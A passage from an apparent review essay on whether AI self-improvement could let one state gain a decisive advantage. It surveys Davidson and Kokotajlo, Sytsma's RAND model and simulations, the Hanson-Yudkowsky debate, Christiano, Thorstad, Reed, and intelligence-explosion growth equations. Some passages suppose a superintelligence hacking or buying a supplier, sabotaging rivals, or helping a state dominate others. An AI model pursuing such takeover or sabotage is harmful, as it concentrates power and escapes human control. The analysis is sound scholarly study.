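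If two economies each grow 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. Suppose both follow the same accelerating path and the smaller one stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the larger economy 128 times the size of the smaller. It then produces more than 99% of their combined output without having taken anything from its rival.

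This argument works like Kokotajlo's example of the two cars, where the gap in time stays fixed while the distance grows, so it has the same weakness. If the follower can use the leader's discoveries, it won't stay 14 years behind.

Trade is another difficulty. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries excluded it and traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow the American one. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can do without trading with the others. He thinks AI might raise a country's share that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 72% of world output, and China could reach two-thirds in the same way. But Britain's rise took four centuries,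 during which other countries copied much of what it invented. An alliance is an easier route, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about half of the world's output.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a state that cut itself off would have to work out for itself how to build them. Davidson thinks a leading state might accept isolation anyway. If isolation cut its output to a third but output then doubled every year, it would return to its original level in about 19 months.

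Davidson considers copying a more serious threat to the lead. A follower can often skip the hard work of discovery by studying a product, hiring people or training its own AI on the answers of the leader's AI. In this scenario, most of the world's workers and factories are outside the leading country, so its AI companies would earn the most by working with them. American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would then also be built in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that were highly profitable for American companies. Davidson thinks the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian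 countries.

Kokotajlo disputed this in the discussion that followed. He argued that if AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, German engineers would still take their usual months or years to dismantle a robot and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the Germans would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because someone copying starts with clues. Each is right under his own assumption, which for Kokotajlo was that only the leader had superintelligence and for Davidson was that the followers' systems were nearly as good.

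Davidson and Kokotajlo then came closer to agreeing. Davidson granted that in a very rapid intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast, and that followers might then be too slow in copying the leader. But he expected improvements in AI software to run out eventually, and the followers then to catch up on AI, possibly with years of factory building still to come. Kokotajlo expected the factory building to overlap with the software gains. He also thought the leader would use its six months to sabotage or outmanoeuvre its rivals, so his argument was no longer only about peaceful growth.

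Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much bargaining power companies such as ASML would have. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligence could buy the company, hack it or lure away its suppliers. Davidson said that such companies keep their secrets on offline computers and in their employees' heads, and that replacing ASML through its suppliers would still take many months.

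How long a lead a state needs depends heavily on how fast robots and factories can reproduce. Davidson estimated that just after AGI they would take about a year to double. A country with a quarter of the world's physical capital would then need about 19 months to match everyone else's combined, even if theirs didn't grow. Six months would raise its share only from 25% to about 32%. If doubling took three months, the country would match the rest of the world in less than five months. Davidson later thought such speeds more plausible than he had at first, because AI might be far better at designing robots by the end of a software explosion.

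A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after its rivals had copied all its technology. Davidson left open whether a country with 60% of the world's economy could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

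Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, expresses this disagreement in equations. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until rivals can no longer catch up. Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they deploy it (z), the amount of hardware they have to run it (h), and the amount of other capital they have (k). The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

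Together they determine the income gap, y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z), with h replacing z when hardware is too scarce to run everything the leader wants to deploy. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, three equations govern how the gaps change:

- Technology: dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)
- Deployment: dz/dt = λz·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y

Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. A negative λx means the follower gradually catches up by copying, like the wind behind both of Kokotajlo's cars. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than knowledge leaks to the follower, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more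 hardware (μ). A hardware shortage slows deployment (τ).

Whether the lead shrinks or grows depends on whether these connections are stronger than the forces of catching up. The condition differs between four cases:

| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | The lead widens if βρ > λxλz | The lead widens if βμ > λx(λh + μ) |
| Investment responds slowly | Same condition, but the income gap opens later | Same condition is sufficient, and delayed feedback can also widen the lead |

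One of Sytsma's illustrations sets all three λs at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With enough hardware, the lead grows because βρ, at 0.08, exceeds λxλz, at 0.0225. If hardware is scarce, βμ is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.015, and the lead shrinks. A shortage can therefore protect the follower. But if hardware investment responds twice as strongly to income, βμ rises to 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.0075, and the lead grows again because the richer bloc's investment relieves its shortage faster than the poorer bloc's does.

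If λx is positive, the lead grows in all four cases for any values of the other parameters within Sytsma's ranges. This is what he means by calling an intelligence explosion sufficient for a decisive economic advantage. An explosion isn't necessary, because the other feedbacks can widen the lead even when λx is negative.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most of them at random. He based the range for λz on the spread of smartphones, and the range for μ on spending levels from today's cloud infrastructure up to a wartime mobilisation of 10% of national income. β and ρ have no precedent, so he let them vary from zero to one. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He counted a run as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires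 the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. At that point, a leader spending 10% of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year.

| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead widens, below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
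| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start barely changes how often the lead widens, but it makes extreme outcomes more common. This fits the equations, in which the λs and the connections determine whether the lead widens or narrows, and the head start affects only how far the leader has got by year 20.

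In the runs where the lead widens but stays below 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years, so the table does not show an 80% chance of dominance. Leads of 100-fold or more result largely from the choice of λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into about 62% of the runs from the start. He derived the upper limit by supposing that only the leader automates AI research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters, and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. The half and the quarter are simplifying assumptions, and Davidson and Kokotajlo were arguing about how much of the speed-up the follower can't reach.

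The runs that reached 100-fold break down as follows:

| What drove the lead | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion present | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Deployment and learning alone | 2 | under 1% |

With λx drawn evenly, roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had an intelligence explosion. On that estimate, nearly four in five of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the rest. Extreme dominance may be possible in principle without an intelligence explosion, but it is rare in this model. Deployment and learning alone seldom produced it, because a leader that deploys more and more AI usually runs short of hardware.

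Even the runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, and the others took longer. Sytsma's results therefore support the idea that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming over years, but not within months.

### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still save itself once the leader was five times as rich. In the first strategy, full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and construction. In the second, ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Each figure below is the share of runs that would have reached 100-fold if the follower had not acted, but did not reach it by year 20 when it did.

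| Strategy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Denial also worked better when it began before the leader was five times as rich. With an intelligence explosion, denial that was both early and strong prevented the gap about a quarter of the time.

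The last column is based on only slightly more than 80 runs. The policies fail against intelligence explosions partly because they are weak. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, when λx can be as high as 0.5, so most explosions continue almost as before. A follower that could steal the leader's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) might close far more of the gap. The model also doesn't include a way for a country with a fifth of its rival's income to cut off that rival's chips. The country would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML.

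### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that more AI always means proportionally more effective labour. If some work still needs people, extra AI adds less and less. He shows in an appendix that this need not prevent a decisive economic advantage, though it would change how fast one develops and what it looks like. He also assumes that both blocs can deploy AI reliably, and leaves out misuse and loss of control. A leader that had to slow down to make its systems safe would lose part of the lead that compounds in his model.

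The numbers also stay fixed for all 20 years, so an intelligence explosion that begins in year one continues at the same rate in year 20, although software improvements might run out long before then, as Davidson expects. Followers might also copy more eagerly as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if catching up becomes easier as the gap widens, a lead that would otherwise grow without limit settles at a very large but finite size.

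A hundredfold income gap would not necessarily give the leader control over other states. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic superiority would lead to military or political dominance, which he says depends on institutions, deterrence and government choices. He also does not model alliances, although a follower that saw itself falling behind would have years to seek them.

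## The case that self-improvement would be gradual, bounded or widely shared

People who doubt that AI self-improvement would give one state a decisive advantage may mean that the improvement would be slow, that it would reach a ceiling, or that many projects would share in it. Each claim challenges a different step in the argument.

Slow improvement rules out a takeoff within hours or days. It also gives rivals time to catch up or intervene, but a state with a year's lead might still dominate them, as Aschenbrenner argues. If AI can never get far beyond the best humans, the leader's system may be unable to breach a rival's defences or overcome its weapons. A ceiling far above human ability would not protect rivals, because the leader could win long before reaching it. If improvement is shared, no state can hold the lead alone, however fast AI advances.

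Someone can hold one of these views without the others. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu doubt an intelligence explosion is plausible but expect the economy to double every year or two. That growth would be extremely fast, but it would come from the whole economy rather than from one system improving itself.

### Hanson: thousands of small improvements

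*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in 2008. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.) Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds tools that help improve one another, keeps the best versions to itself, and plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should find a self-improving AI project more believable.

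The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals email, hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse, which the public had never seen before. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools had never made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

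Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, like the one in Grace's example of faster internet searches at Google. A mouse makes editing easier, but most of the work of writing happens in the brain, which Engelbart could not redesign. An AI could improve the part that does the thinking. Yudkowsky accepted that a project that produces only 1% of the progress it uses will gain little from raising its own productivity. So an AI project has to do most of its own research before self-improvement can put it far ahead of everyone else.

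The two men also disagreed about what makes an AI system better. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, or overall design, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or swap. If systems improve mainly through content, and developers follow common standards and trade with one another, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. A project could break away only by finding a series of powerful design insights that its rivals lacked, and Hanson saw little sign of such insights in AI research. He thought even 20 of them, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would be nowhere near enough, since together they would multiply it only about a million times. Yudkowsky answered that better design can achieve what greater quantity can't. He pointed out that four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one human but can't do a human's work.

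Hanson also appealed to history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all trace of any other on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided. He thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Within a century, he expected another transition, to economic growth hundreds or thousands of times faster than today's, and he expected it to last several years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast of roughly a decade and objects that it isn't clear why the next transition should follow the pattern of earlier ones.

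Hanson was arguing mainly against takeover by a single project, and he was less firm about countries. He thought AI would most likely begin with computer copies of human brains, and in that scenario he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He accepted that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

About 15 years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored both men's predictions and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. Modern AI needed far more compute than Yudkowsky had expected, and developers can reuse parts of one neural network in another, or average the weights of two models that share an ancestor. Several readers disagreed, pointing out that transfer between models trained separately is much harder, and that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. Hanson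 had also admired Cyc, a project that tried to build AI from hand-written knowledge, but the field took a different approach.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed too. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes how the company Mechanize builds training exercises for AI systems, with one engineer spending a week fixing one failure observed in a leading model. This looks much like Hanson's slow accumulation of content. But *Lossy self-improvement*, which agrees with Hanson that there will be no fast takeoff, describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating their hold on the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Competition among a few companies makes it harder for one of them to take over the world, but it protects rival states much less if all the companies are in the same country.

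### Christiano: the slightly worse system comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and before that, one that is poor at it. He expected developers to use each one as soon as it was worth the cost. By the time the excellent system arrived, research would already be moving much faster everywhere, and rivals would have systems only slightly worse.

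Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double, so even this slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in history.

The comparison between humans and apes seems to count against Christiano's view, since a fairly small change in the brain was followed by farming, science and spaceflight. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so there was room for a large gain once that ability began to matter. AI developers are constantly trying to make their systems useful, which should leave less room for a sudden jump.

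Defenders of a fast takeoff can reply that a small difference in ability may greatly change the result. In a nuclear pile where each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, a single neutron produces about 100 in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the average in the Chicago pile, the reaction keeps growing. Similarly, an AI system slightly worse than one that starts runaway improvement might not start it. But unlike neutrons, AI systems can do ordinary work, so the slightly worse system could still speed up research and make money.

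As Christiano expected, AI coding agents came into use while they were still well short of replacing researchers. Rendall and colleagues think that we may already be seeing the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because these agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. But the world economy is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If superintelligence arrived before growth reached that rate, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI had improved step by step.

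### Thorstad: five doubts about runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect its intelligence then to grow faster and faster until it is many times greater than ours. Rendall and colleagues cite this paper and Reed's essay as possibly the two strongest pieces against an intelligence explosion.

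In one of Bostrom's models of a fast takeoff, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even an AI that doubled in intelligence every two years would need 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad thinks a claim of such unusually fast growth needs strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

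Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as much research effort. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

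The chip industry can also be used to argue the other side. Ideas became harder to find for more than 40 years, yet progress stayed exponential because companies kept adding researchers and money. An AI developer could add researchers much faster by running more copies of its best system. Whether progress speeds up then depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty, which is what r measures. Thorstad's examples show that the difficulty rises, but not that it would rise faster than an AI workforce could grow.

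Thorstad also argues that the slowest step limits the whole process. As with Harris's six-month lead, if a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can speed up at most tenfold. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power supplies, and he thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good argument against a takeoff in hours but a weaker one against a takeoff in months, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one year. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a calculation in which automating AI research greatly speeds up progress even though r is below 1.

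Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses the argument about slow steps as a formula. A researcher repeatedly picks an idea to test, and a share p of the available ideas would work. With probability β, which stands for the researcher's intelligence, the researcher picks the best idea, and otherwise picks at random. Each test therefore succeeds with probability

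β + (1 − β)p

If p, the share of ideas that would work, is 1%, a researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 10.9% of tests and one with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 90.1%. The more intelligent researcher is about eight times as fast, and can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare good ideas are. If p is 50%, the more intelligent one is only 1.7 times as fast. Test length also matters. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time in a field where each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 where each test took one.

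The limit of nine depends on the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of what to test. A superintelligence might also invent quicker tests, run many at once or learn more from each. The model also gives no value of β for a human researcher. The more reliable part of Luuk's argument is that work can't go faster than its essential experiments allow, and he accepts that this is a much weaker limit in purely digital fields. Yudkowsky made a similar point when Hanson questioned whether a few weeks would be enough, noting that an ordinary processor can perform about a million billion operations, one after another, in a week.

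Thorstad next points to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, pushing more energy through a circuit risks overheating it, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware to improve more slowly, but better software could still get more out of existing chips, and the limits don't imply a ceiling near human ability. Yudkowsky noted that a brain gives off about a million times as much heat per operation as physics requires. Thorstad doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

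Finally, he doubts whether intelligence grows in proportion to the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. On this evidence, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to improve faster than exponentially.

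The result depends on the unit of measurement, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and a state facing a stronger opponent would care about the odds.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. A serious candidate now is the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, judged by how long they would take a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. The measure mostly covers software, and a system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. Developers also greatly increased their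 spending on compute during those years, so the trend doesn't show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. But it weakens the claim that performance improves only in a straight line.

### What Thorstad's criticism does to Bostrom's equation

Thorstad's criticism of the reasoning behind Bostrom's fastest growth curve is stronger. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed about the same. If so, recalcitrance must have been falling as the systems improved, because the same effort was producing larger gains. Once the AI supplied most of the effort, that effort would rise while recalcitrance fell, and growth would accelerate towards infinity.

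Doubling hardware capacity came to require 18 times as much research, so hardware had probably been getting harder to improve, or more "recalcitrant" in Bostrom's term. Bostrom might still be right about the future if AI software turns out to be easier to improve than chips, but the history of chips doesn't support him.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed to Alan Turing, who designed the computer although his ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than him but much worse at designing machines.

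If Thorstad is right, one power is less likely to dominate, because others have more time to compete and react. He was writing about the danger from an AI system acting for itself, but the same reasoning applies to a state that hopes to use one.

### Reed: practice needs the real world

Reed accepts that AI systems may soon do all of AI research. He denies that this would quickly make them superhuman at everything else, because getting good at something requires practice and most kinds of practice are possible only in the real world.

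Computer code is an exception, since the internet contains millions of programs that AI systems can study and imitate. For most other work, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of the work itself, so a system that learned faster from each example would still have no examples to learn from. Reed compares this to learning chess from the commentary without seeing the games. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, writes well about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

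Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI can raise its score in a simulation without a matching rise in real ability. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. On SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI that spent a year improving itself inside a data centre might raise all its scores and then fail outside it. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how millions of customers will respond to a product that isn't yet on sale.

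The best reply is that people become good at things evolution never prepared them for, such as designing aircraft. An AI that learned from experience as efficiently as a person, but thought much faster, could start work outside the data centre unprepared and still improve very quickly. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. They already have games, programs and mathematical problems, but nobody knows whether these are varied enough.

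Reed published the essay in May 2026, before any laboratory had fully automated AI research, so his main prediction remains untested. His observation that AI has improved fastest at coding fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that developers have worked hardest on coding.

Reed's argument has an important gap when applied to rival states, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, and a state can practise on copies of many of its rival's computer systems. His argument is much stronger for weapons. He doubts that a future AI could design a better drone for Ukraine without getting advice from the front and seeing its first prototypes crash. A state would have to supply that experience, and a state already at war has more of it than one that only has the best AI.

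### Narayanan and Kapoor: from invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process by which people and organisations learn to use them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults said they used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

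Rendall and colleagues report a similar doubt about how much AI could speed up economic growth, since even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it can be used. Weapons would face the same delays. Even if a superintelligence designed a new missile defence in an afternoon, its government could still take years to build it.

But an AI laboratory can speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. *Lossy self-improvement* describes AI tools as abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs, which suggests that adoption is fastest where self-improvement would begin. A government at war can also order its forces to adopt new technology much faster than a market would. Slow adoption is therefore a better argument against quick military dominance than against a quick takeoff. It applies least to cyberattacks, because the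 target has already installed the machines the attacker wants to use.

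## How fast could AI systems improve themselves?

Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find comes mostly from medicines and computer chips. Economists and AI researchers have tried to measure this effect for AI software, and to work out what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brings these estimates together. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible, but describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

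### The software loop

AI can improve through better hardware or better software, which includes algorithms, code and training data. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

In their version of the loop, each better AI system enlarges the research workforce that builds the next one.

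An AI company could have a workforce equivalent to millions of human researchers. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could produce 20 million working days of research every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a workforce of between 2 million and 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top human researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

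Twenty million researchers wouldn't make progress thousands of times as fast, though, because many of them would try the same ideas and the easiest discoveries would soon run out. The economist Charles Jones's 1995 model includes both effects, and most recent work on intelligence explosions starts from it.

### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute for the same result. Jones's equation for the speed of progress is

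dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. (λ and β have nothing to do with the same letters in Sytsma's and Luuk's models.)

The exponent λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the rate by only 41%.

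The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same number of researchers adds a fixed amount of efficiency each year, so the percentage gain shrinks over time.

While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, L depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord therefore replaces L with C·A, where C is the amount of compute available for research. The equation becomes

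dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If the amount of compute stays fixed, δ·C^λ is a constant, k, and the equation reduces to

dA/dt = k · A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls toward zero over time. When p is 1, efficiency grows by a constant percentage. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which the equation gives an infinite value for A. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The equation must stop describing reality before that date.

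Most of the literature reports r, the returns to research effort, which in this model is λ/β. It is easy to confuse r with p because both are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, and Ord uses the letter r for the exponent called p here. A value of r above 1 means that progress would speed up, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, r is 2 and p is 1.4. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is still 2 but p is only 1.1, and progress accelerates far more gently.

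The equation also describes growth in the number of AI researchers, but not in their intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion and thinks the equation may understate what could happen, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and compared its growth with estimates of how quickly the field's software became more efficient.

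The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean accelerating progress in all three fields, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, so its low end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which the feedback would die out.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which today's language models use and which owe much to work on computer vision. For efficiency, they had only average growth rates, so they had to assume that software had improved steadily.

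They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure has a bias of its own, because it leaves out the academic research OpenAI drew on. That research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

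The evidence doesn't settle whether there would be an intelligence explosion, because a small error in the data can push the estimate of r across the threshold where the model's behavior changes completely.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The next doubling takes about 3.4 months, and the one after that 2.6 months. After eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about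 five weeks.

This calculation begins on the day AI systems take over all AI research, which hasn't happened yet. It also assumes that r stays constant and that neither compute nor data runs short.

Some of the inputs look too high. Duplicated effort should keep λ at 1 or below, but the average here is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 23 months. The starting pace is also high. A doubling every 4.5 months makes software about six times as efficient each year, whereas a common estimate for the first and longest stage of training is threefold. Starting from threefold, reaching the tenfold pace would take more than two years.

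Neither change would do much to reassure a rival state, because in both cases progress still becomes ten times as fast within a few years of full automation. That is enough for Aschenbrenner's argument, but a takeoff within hours requires something much more extreme.

An infinite series of doublings would take only 19 months in total. The tenfold pace arrives at month 17, so almost all the explosive growth would have to happen in the last two months before the asymptote, where the equation is least reliable.

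### Why growth might never reach an asymptote

Improvement is continuous in the growth equation, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up the sound from its own speaker. If the speaker is 30 metres away, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes about that long to reach the microphone.

Because self-improvement happens in rounds, the length of each round, or generation time, is very important. If every round takes at least a week, only a limited number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains. Ord proves that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many fit into that time. Rounds lasting 1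 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but not fast enough, because their total length grows without limit.

If the rounds of improvement get shorter fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters. Efficiency could rise by less in every round and still approach infinity within a finite time, as long as the total gain kept growing without limit.

Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. His simplest case is dA/dt = A·log(A), where the growth rate is log(A), which grows exponentially. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, about 25 million after two, and a 21-digit number after three. Growth like this might occur if each AI researcher learned a little from all the others, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number.

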